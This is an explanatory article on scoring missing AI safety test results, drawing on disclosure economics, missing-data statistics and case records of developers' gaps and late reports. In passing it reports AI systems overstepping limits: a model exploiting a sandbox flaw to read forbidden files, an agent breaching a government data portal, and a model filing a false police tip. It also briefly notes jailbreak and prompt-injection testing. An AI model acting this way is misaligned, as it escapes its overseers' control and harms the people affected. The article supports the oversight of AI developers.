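# How to score missing results in AI safety reports: disclosure theory, missing-data statistics and the record of reporting rules

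## What counts as silence in AI safety reporting?

AI safety reporting is the publication of evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users. Some also comes from reviews of incidents in which a model misbehaved. A safety result is the outcome of any such test, study or review, and the developer is the company or research group that holds the result or could produce it.

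Developers have a lot of freedom over which safety results they publish, so their reports have gaps, and anyone who rates a developer has to decide how to score a missing result. Counting it as a failed test can be unfair to a developer that had a sound reason not to run the test. Leaving it out of the average favours a developer that hid a bad score. The right choice depends largely on why the result is missing, which is usually hard to tell from outside.

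### Who tests and who rates

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of its tests in-house and brought in outside testers for others, including METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own. Academic researchers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models when developers give them access. These groups have different interests and disclosure habits, as *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), points out.

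The main public record is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or model report. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to the model's honesty. A typical entry gives a score and a point of comparison. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything over 0.80 as notable. The card also includes unflattering findings. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing, and read files it was not supposed to read.

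An evaluator is anyone who rates a developer or a model from such documents, including regulators, auditors, corporate buyers and the compilers of public scorecards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists by developer which dangerous abilities each card covers and how much it discloses about method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' written safety policies, and gave one company 64% for the transparency of its evaluation results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares Anthropic's card for an earlier pair of models with cards from OpenAI and Google, judging the documents without testing the models.

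AI safety reports vary in how much they cover. In an earlier edition of its record, the Future of Life Institute noted a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations. Even full model cards are hard to compare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) observes that developers often test different things, or run the same test with different versions, tools and settings.

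### Five situations that look alike

Silence is the absence of a safety result from a report, whatever the reason. At least five different situations produce it.

**Nobody ran the test.** Often the test takes too much work. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would probably not change its risk assessment. Tests can also become too easy for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired two tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. Sometimes outside testers cannot get access to the model. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the UK institute would not receive new models from either company.

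A developer may also rely on results from a closely related model. OpenAI did not rerun most of its safety tests on the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which spends more computation on each answer, because it considered the ordinary setting's results strong proxies. It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near one of the company's danger thresholds. That exception was sensible, judging by *the current sota model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), which describes accidentally running a biology benchmark on a later Pro model instead of the standard version and noticing a considerable gain.

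A stated reason for omitting a result deserves some weight, and more if the developer gave it before anyone could know the result. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores track biological viability. Future models' scores can hardly have influenced that decision. An unexplained omission is more suspect, since a developer may skip a test because it expects to do badly.

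**The developer ran the test and withheld the result.** Withholding a result because of what it showed is selective reporting, and it has the strongest claim to a harsh score. A well-documented case involves ability scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built on users' votes between models' answers. The site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points, and experiments on the live site produced gains even from identical models. Developers could use the same method with safety scores.

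Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer withheld a result or never ran the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the system card covered only the companion model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and the co-author would bet that OpenAI had not tested Pro as fully, but they could find no public information either way. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, though the companies may have tested privately.

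Developers can have good reasons to withhold test material. Published questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and published test questions can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. These reasons mostly apply to the questions and attack methods, and it is harder to see why they would require a developer to hide the score. ISED advises testers who withhold a dangerous dataset to disclose how they built and checked it, so that readers can still interpret the result.

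**The developer reported the result too vaguely to use.** In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on nine kinds of context, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average grade was 0.86. Reports did tolerably well on what the testers examined (1.25) but poorly on how much access the testers had to the model (0.35) and on who chose and paid them (0.15). The grades measure only how thoroughly the tests were reported, so a well-run test can still get a low grade.

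Missing context can change what a number means. In ISED's example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, so a reader who sees only the 83 cannot tell whether a rival's 87 is really better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises giving results only for models with safeguards switched on, because this makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them. A vague result still narrows the possibilities somewhat, which is an argument for partial credit.

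**The developer reported late.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published any. The card, when it came, was six pages long, and a policy specialist quoted by Fortune called it "meager", so a report can be both late and vague. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

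An evaluator can learn as much about a model from a late result as from a punctual one. But a late result doesn't help people who relied on the model in the meantime, and giving it full credit would mean no penalty for delay. Corrections need separate treatment, because marking down every late change would discourage them. OpenAI, for example, revised its health scores for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after publishing the card because it had found a misconfiguration in the original runs.

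**The developer gave the result only to a regulator or private auditor.** California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give the public high-level or redacted summaries and share sensitive detail with regulators and trusted third parties, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form.

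Here someone other than the developer has seen the evidence and may be able to act on it, which is much better than concealment, but a public evaluator still has no number to enter. Intermediate forms of disclosure exist. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes what a developer can tell outside testers about its internal tests, from yes-or-no attestations through details of method to full transcripts. A regulator's confirmation that a model met a stated threshold would justify more credit than the developer's assurance that the regulator has the evidence.

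In all five situations, an evaluator needs a list of expected results to count what is missing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Officials later declined to produce key documents about the framework for a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Sometimes the developer supplies the missing entry itself, as when OpenAI disclosed that its staff had noticed agents communicating with other agents working for the same user, and that none of its published measurements captured this.

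### The evaluator's two jobs

An evaluator who scores a missing result may be trying to estimate how safe the model is, to give developers a reason to test and publish, or both. These aims can require different scores.

Suppose a developer reports nothing on a test where comparable models score about 0.80, with higher meaning safer, and the evaluator has no sign of concealment. The best estimate of the missing score may well be close to 0.80. But if the evaluator enters 0.80, the developer has little to gain from running the test, and a developer that ran it and got 0.40 does better by not reporting the result. Entering zero removes the incentive to withhold a low score. However, a buyer will naturally read the zero as a description of the model and conclude that it is far more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

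Two papers support trying to estimate missing scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a missing benchmark score doesn't show whether a model lacks the ability or the result went unreported, and that funders who confuse the two will undercount progress where independent testing is weakest. Missing scores are also often predictable. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted hidden benchmark scores from a model's other scores with a median error of 4.6 points. But the scores they hid had already been published, so their result is weak evidence of how well the method would predict scores that a developer chose to withhold.

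Rewarding disclosure also carries a risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for summarising what developers report, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when it measures only documentation. For example, a developer could choose easy tests and report all of them.

If silence is a sign of poor safety, a single score can both estimate safety and encourage reporting, because a low score for a missing result is then accurate. Unraveling is the economic argument that readers should interpret silence this way. If that argument doesn't hold for a particular missing result, the evaluator may need to publish a safety estimate and a separate score for reporting.

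### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing, because the valid ways of handling the missing data depend on it. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) acknowledge in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the names of the three classes are confusing.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, seen or unseen. For example, a storage fault might destroy the records of three safety tests by chance. The surviving results would then be a fair sample of all the results.

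Data are *missing at random* when the missing values may differ from the observed ones, but other observed information fully accounts for the difference. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's medical example, doctors measure the blood pressure of young, healthy patients less often, so the missing readings tend to be lower, but among patients of the same age and health, missing and recorded readings are similar. For AI, suppose developers run an expensive biology test on nearly all large models but on only some small ones, and pick the small ones without regard to how they might score. Small models will have more missing results and probably safer scores, but an evaluator who knows each model's size can adjust for this difference.

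Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. A developer creates such gaps by looking at each result and publishing only the good ones. If two models of the same size have identical published scores but one lacks a result for deception, that model is more likely to be the worse one, and readers cannot tell this from the rest of the table.

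An evaluator cannot tell from the published scores which of the last two descriptions applies, because the answer depends on the missing values. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how developers decide what to test and report. The five situations also do not correspond one-to-one with the three classes. If a developer skips a test because it expects a bad outcome, the result is missing not at random even though no score exists, and the unseen value is what the test would have shown. A result delayed because it is embarrassing is also missing not at random until it is published.

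Published AI results are plainly not missing completely at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3% of the cells, with popular models on popular benchmarks over-represented. Popularity is observable, so this pattern alone does not show that anyone hid results. Gaps in many tests at once complicate the analysis further. *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables* (2023) points out that the informal definitions hold for gaps in a single variable, and that when several variables have gaps, the analyst must also consider which values go missing together.

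### A ten-test example

In a simple example, a public list contains ten safety tests for one model, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. (On tests of dangerous ability, such as the virology tasks on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, higher scores are usually less safe, so an evaluator would have to reverse them first.) The developer reports seven results, with a mean of 0.80, and the other three are missing. The evaluator gives all ten tests equal weight and has set a pass mark of 0.70 for the overall mean. The evaluator doesn't yet know which of the five situations produced the three gaps, or whether all three have the same cause.

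## How often are safety results missing, and what do we know about why?

Developers of real AI systems often leave out more results than the developer in the ten-test example, who leaves out three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or editing files with little supervision. The researchers searched for public information on eight safety items per agent and found none for 135 of the 240 items, or 56%.

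### Agents, models and Chinese releases

The eight items include guardrails, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents, so the 56% covers more than missing test results. Information about testing was missing more often. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

The researchers worked from public material and did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and companies had four weeks to send corrections. Companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so the researchers may have missed some published results. They entered "None found" where they could find no information and "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist. An evaluator who merges the two codes treats information the researchers could not find as if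 they had confirmed it did not exist.

Some results are missing because people disagree about what needs testing. Nearly all the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which has usually had its own safety tests, but the index was meant to record only what developers disclosed about the agent. Staufer defends this choice in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, arguing that critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the underlying model. Agents that act with the least supervision presumably have the greatest need for separate tests. Of the 13 agents that the team placed at the frontier of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

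An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do and little about safety. For the 2025 agents, the gap between published ability and safety results is modest, because developers reported ability benchmarks for only nine of the 30. The gap is much larger for the underlying models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tabulates which results developers reported for seven well-known models on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible ability results but only 5 of the 63 possible safety results, and three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

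However, a developer with a blank in the safety table may still have published safety evidence. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the leading companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but that they rarely report the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Some of the nine benchmarks may also have become too easy to be worth running. A count based on a fixed list of benchmarks therefore measures how comparable developers' results are more than how open the developers are. Counting companies instead gives a less extreme figure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another scorecard, found that 4 of 13 had tested for risks before release and published the results.

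The lowest reporting rate comes from SemiAnalysis's review of Chinese models. According to China Economic Review, which relays a Reuters story, the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and the result was available by launch in only nine (1.1% of all models). Another 813 models had no safety disclosure at all, which leaves 13 for which the company disclosed something about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

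The nine companies average about 95 releases each, so the total of 857 probably includes many minor versions and small models, for which a developer might reasonably rely on tests of a larger related model. The percentages cannot be used to compare these companies with American ones unless someone counts American releases by the same rule.

Some Chinese testing also happens outside the developers' own reports. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which companies register for safety assessments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Z.ai, one of the nine companies, as having worked with the academy. Chinese developers' models may therefore be tested more often than results are published, although buyers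 gain little from results they cannot see.

### Results that cover only part of the risk

The danger from a model depends both on what it can do and on how reliably its safeguards stop it from helping a malicious user. Developers measure what the model can do by testing a version without safeguards, and they measure how well the safeguards work by testing the version with safeguards that they intend to release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) checked which of these measurements developers had reported for dangerous abilities, and found both only in OpenAI's report on o1.

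| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | No | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) | No | Basic tests only |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Unclear | Unclear |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | No | No |

Llama 3.1 is hard to classify because Meta gave no figures. Meta said only that it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in malicious users' ability to do harm with the model.

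Bowen and colleagues then ran a small experiment that shows why one measurement is not enough. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Next they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. A reader given only the first set of scores would rate GPT-4o and o1 as equally dangerous, while one given only the second would not learn that o1 knows much more chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would matter if an attacker got around o1's safeguards.

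The table covers older models, and reporting has changed since. The post appeared in July 2025 but still describes the system card for o3, OpenAI's next model, as forthcoming, although OpenAI had published it in April. Also in July, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited OpenAI with assessing risks on models before safeguards were applied.

Even a detailed report can omit what a reader needs to interpret its scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully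 met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which include providing a sample test question and specifying what evidence would show the report's conclusions to be wrong.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than those totals suggest, because the reports had different strengths. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for these risks, and they note that some others published too little to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's Llama 4 card mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people carry out attacks with such weapons, but doesn't disclose their scope or method.

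Two of the omissions made a model look less capable than it was. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, which requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably hid the improvement. OpenAI may not have chosen the easier version for that reason, since the test's makers publicly recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out.

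### Late and missing reports

Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first version. Reed and colleagues examined a later version, published on June 27, 2025, twelve weeks after a spokesperson had called the documentation "forthcoming".

Some models never get a report of their own. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, as having no technical safety report. OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Anthropic gives a similar reason for skipping its most laborious studies on lesser models, but it still publishes a card that shows which tests it ran. When a developer publishes no card, readers cannot check whether the model was too weak to need one. In the case of GPT-5.4 Pro, the model missing from the card was instead the stronger of the two.

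Lack of time may explain some gaps. EA Crux Project cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from weeks or months to "just a few days". Testers with so little time are likely to run fewer tests. The resulting gaps would not depend on any score, but by setting such a short deadline the company would still have chosen to know less about its model.

Developers have also been slow to report incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Such delays can be partly due to weak monitoring rather than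 concealment, because a developer may not notice an incident right away. Late incident reports are also harder to count than late system cards, because an evaluator knows when a company releases a model, but nobody outside the company knows how many incidents there were to report.

### Untested or withheld?

None of these counts separates tests that nobody ran from tests whose results developers withheld. Surveying the companies helps a little. The Future of Life Institute learned this way that one company had given outside testers more than five weeks of access to a model version not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who relied only on published documents might have recorded no such access. But survey answers are still the company's own account, and a company with embarrassing results can decline to answer.

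The most direct way to learn why safety results go missing would be to compare withheld results with published ones. Few withheld AI safety results have surfaced, so nobody can yet say whether they are worse on average, or by how much. Reruns of published tests are a weak substitute. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases in which a better-run test revealed more ability. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%.

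In both cases the original score made the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than the rerun did. But Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, and they show weak testing, not concealment. Despite the jump in its score, Meta's model did not turn out to have dangerous hacking abilities.

Evidence of selective reporting is stronger for ability scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the study of private testing on Chatbot Arena, found that Meta had tried 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. Suppose all 27 were exactly as good as a rival model, and each had a 5% chance of appearing significantly better by chance. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one would appear significantly better would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

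Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their results are not independent, and the true chance is lower. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions require as strict a test as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Outsiders don't know the correlation or the number of versions, so for each assumed correlation, Yang and Chen work out the largest number of hidden versions a developer could have tried before its published lead stops counting as evidence of a real advantage. In one illustration with a correlation of 0.56, a lead still counts as evidence if the developer tried 17 hidden versions, but not if it tried 27.

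They applied this method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on fixed benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically meaningful even if the developer had tried only one version. One of the other three leads would also not be meaningful if the developer had tried as few as three versions. On this leaderboard, ordinary noise undermines far more rankings than hidden selection does.

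A developer would gain less by publishing only the safest of several scores where few people compare scores, and more where a buyer or regulator sets a pass mark. We don't know whether developers do this. They could make it much easier to check by stating how many versions they tested and how they chose the one they reported.

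## Why would a reader take silence as bad news, and when does that reasoning fail?

Few withheld AI safety results have ever surfaced, so an evaluator cannot look up how bad they tend to be. Economists have approached the same problem by asking who gains from silence. A company with a good result normally wants people to see it, so a missing result is more likely to be a poor one. Under certain conditions, this reasoning implies that every company will publish its result unless it has the worst one possible. Economists call this argument unraveling, and its classic versions are in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981).

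### Unraveling step by step

Suppose many developers have each run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a safer model. Each developer knows its own score, can publish it or say nothing, and wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

If readers learn nothing from silence, they will assume that a silent developer has an average score, 0.5. A developer with 0.7 then loses 0.2 by saying nothing, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 0.5. The developers that are still silent have scores between 0 and 0.5, and readers who realise this lower their estimate to the new average, 0.25. Now the developers between 0.25 and 0.5 do better by publishing, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. The estimate halves each time and is below 0.001 by the tenth step. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain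 from publishing.

Nobody has to go through these steps, because a reader can work out where they end. Let v be the score that readers assign to silence. Developers with scores above v publish, so the silent ones have scores from 0 to v, with an average of v/2. The readers' estimate is accurate only if v = v/2, which means v = 0. Economists call this an equilibrium because readers' beliefs match what developers do and no developer can gain by acting differently. The scores don't have to be evenly spread. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, proves the same result for any continuous distribution of scores with a lowest and a highest value.

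Grossman's example is a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should conclude there are exactly six. In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has said.

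Readers can use the same logic to score the vague results that are common in AI safety reports. If a developer says only that its model passed a test with a pass mark of 0.70, a sceptical reader should record the score as 0.70, because a developer whose model scored 0.90 would have said so.

Grossman also showed that unraveling doesn't require competition. Even a monopolist that will never see its customers again does best to reveal everything. The result matters for AI because a developer with a new kind of model may have no close rival for a while.

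### What the argument assumes

Silence is worth zero only if readers know that the developer holds the result, can check it once it is published, and infer that a withheld result is bad. Publishing must also be free, and everyone must agree on which results are better. Grossman and Milgrom acknowledged how strong these assumptions are. Grossman's argument covers facts a buyer can easily check, like the weight of a diamond, and excludes claims like a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. In Milgrom's basic model, a buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

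The simple argument also assumes that developers care mainly about how readers rate them now. Companies disclose bad news quite often, and Smith cites a statistical study of company forecasts which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear that investors will sue them for hiding problems. Anthropic may have had similar reasons for reporting that its model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, although the simple argument also predicts that a developer will publish bad news if readers would otherwise imagine something worse.

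A few trusting readers can stop the unraveling. Suppose one reader in five assumes that a silent developer has an average score, while the rest correctly estimate the average score of the silent developers. The trusting readers raise a silent developer's average rating above the sceptics' estimate, so developers with scores below about 0.17 do better by saying nothing. The sceptics should then estimate a silent developer's score at about 0.08. If half of all readers are trusting, the cutoff rises to 0.33 and the correct estimate to 0.17. Experiments are needed to find out how sceptical readers are in practice.

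### When the developer may have no result

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that readers know the developer holds the result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped this assumption to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. The model's main feature is that a company with nothing to report cannot prove it. A seller with bad news can therefore hide among sellers with no news, as Dye (2015) describes in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*.

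Let p be the chance that the developer holds a result, and keep the scores evenly spread between 0 and 1. A developer that holds a result publishes it if it is above some cutoff t. Silence can then arise in two ways:

- The developer has no result. This happens with probability 1 − p, and the unknown score is 0.5 on average.
- The developer holds a result below t. This happens with probability pt, and the hidden score is t/2 on average.

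The fair value of silence is the average of 0.5 and t/2, weighted by these probabilities:

value of silence = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so the value of silence must equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

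The disclosure cutoff is therefore also the score that an accurate reader should give to silence. The share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − p), and the chance that a silent developer is hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the developer holds a result (p) | Cutoff and fair value of silence (t) | Share of developers that are silent | Chance that silence hides a result | Average hidden score |
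|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% | 0.05 |

A small doubt about whether the developer has a result makes a big difference to how readers value silence. When they are 99% sure that it has one, they value silence at 0.091, and they would have to be about 99.7% sure before that value fell to 0.05. Most developers with results publish them, so those without results make up a much larger share of silent developers than of all developers. When p is 0.99, one developer in 100 has no result and nine are hiding one, so one in ten silent developers has no result.

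The fair value is the correct average for silent developers, but it is wrong for nearly every one of them. With p at 0.9, about 32 developers in 100 are silent. Ten of them have no result and would average 0.5 if tested. The other 22 are hiding scores that average 0.12. An evaluator who gives all 32 the fair value of 0.240 scores the untested developers too low, on average, and those hiding results too high.

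Giving silent developers a score of zero might be useful as a penalty, but it does not estimate their safety. Smith notes that the equilibrium value is the lowest average that silent developers could have under any pattern of disclosure. With p at 0.9, strategic withholding could not bring their average below 0.240, because the untested developers among them raise it.

In the ten-test example, the developer published seven results with a mean of 0.80, left out three, and needed an overall mean of 0.70 to pass. If the omissions carried no information and each missing score could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the evaluator would enter 0.5 for each, and the developer would pass with 0.71. With p at 0.5, the evaluator would enter 0.414 for each, and the developer would narrowly fail with 0.684. With p at 0.9, the overall mean would be 0.632. This calculation does not use the seven published scores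 to estimate the missing three, although good scores on similar tests would be a reason to expect higher ones.

An evaluator with such evidence can adjust the formula by changing the range of scores. If comparable models all score between 0.6 and 1, the fair value of silence with p at 0.9 lies 0.240 of the way up that range, at about 0.70. The share of developers that stay silent doesn't change. Smith shows that the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution don't affect how often companies disclose either. A developer's silence is therefore just as suspicious in a field where nearly all models do well, but the evaluator should expect the hidden score to be higher.

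### How likely is it that the developer has a result?

The formula is only as accurate as the evaluator's estimate of p, which depends on the developer and the test. Google's spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so while the model card was missing, p was close to 1 for Google's safety results as a whole, though not necessarily for any particular test. There was no public information on whether GPT-5.4 Pro had been tested, so reasonable estimates of p could differ a lot. A developer that reported a test for its last three models has probably run it again, but it is less likely to have run a test that came out a week before the release.

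The reader's estimate should also fall as the silence continues. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) models a company that receives news about its value at random moments, while investors cannot see whether any has arrived. The longer the company says nothing, the more likely it is that bad news has come in, so its share price drifts down even if nothing has gone wrong. By the same reasoning, a gap in a system card is weaker evidence of a bad result on the day of release than six months later, when the developer has had ample time to run the test. If p, the probability that the developer has a result, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over that time, the fair value of silence falls from 0.414 to 0.240.

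Outside news can lead a developer to publish a result it had withheld. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news on their own, managers may respond with information showing that things are less bad than people fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Suppose a developer is hiding a score of 0.20 while readers estimate the missing score at 0.24. An outside tester then reports a serious weakness in the model, and readers lower their estimate to 0.10. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.20. If the developer's own test took place months earlier, readers also learn that it had withheld the score, and they can raise p for its other omissions.

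### When publishing has a cost

A developer that certainly has a result may keep it private for a reason other than embarrassment. Verrecchia modelled this in 1983 by adding a fixed cost of disclosure, c, and Smith's slides present his model alongside Dye's. c must be in the same units as the score, so c = 0.1 means that publishing harms the developer as much as losing 0.1 from its score.

A developer with score x now publishes only if x − c is at least the value of silence. If the cutoff is t, the silent developers have scores from 0 to t, and silence is worth their average, t/2. At the cutoff, t − c = t/2, so t = 2c and silence is worth c. With a cost of 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and readers should value their silence at 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes, and silence is worth 0.5 because it no longer separates good results from bad ones.

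A silent developer that would really lose something by publishing therefore deserves much less credit than one might expect. Every developer in this model would lose the same amount by publishing, but those with high scores publish anyway because they gain more than they lose. An evaluator who accepts that a developer would lose 0.1 by publishing should still give its missing result only 0.1.

Silence gives no information about the result if a law, a contract or a policy the developer adopted before testing forbids publication whatever the score. The fair value for the missing score is then the ordinary average. Such a policy deserves credit only if outsiders can see that the developer also withholds good results.

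Smith suggests choosing between the two models by asking what outsiders know. The cost model fits when a company clearly has the information, as with its internal profit figures for each line of business. Dye's model fits when disclosure would cost the company little and outsiders don't know whether it has anything to disclose. Smith gives clinical trials by drug companies as an example. In AI, the cost model fits a developer that describes a test in its system card but redacts the score, while Dye's model fits a developer whose card does not mention the test.

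### What publication costs an AI developer

**Misuse.** Details of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model can help others do the same. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They withheld the attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and reserved the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. But they published the results. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to about 11% of ordinary harmful prompts and about 19% of the jailbreak versions.

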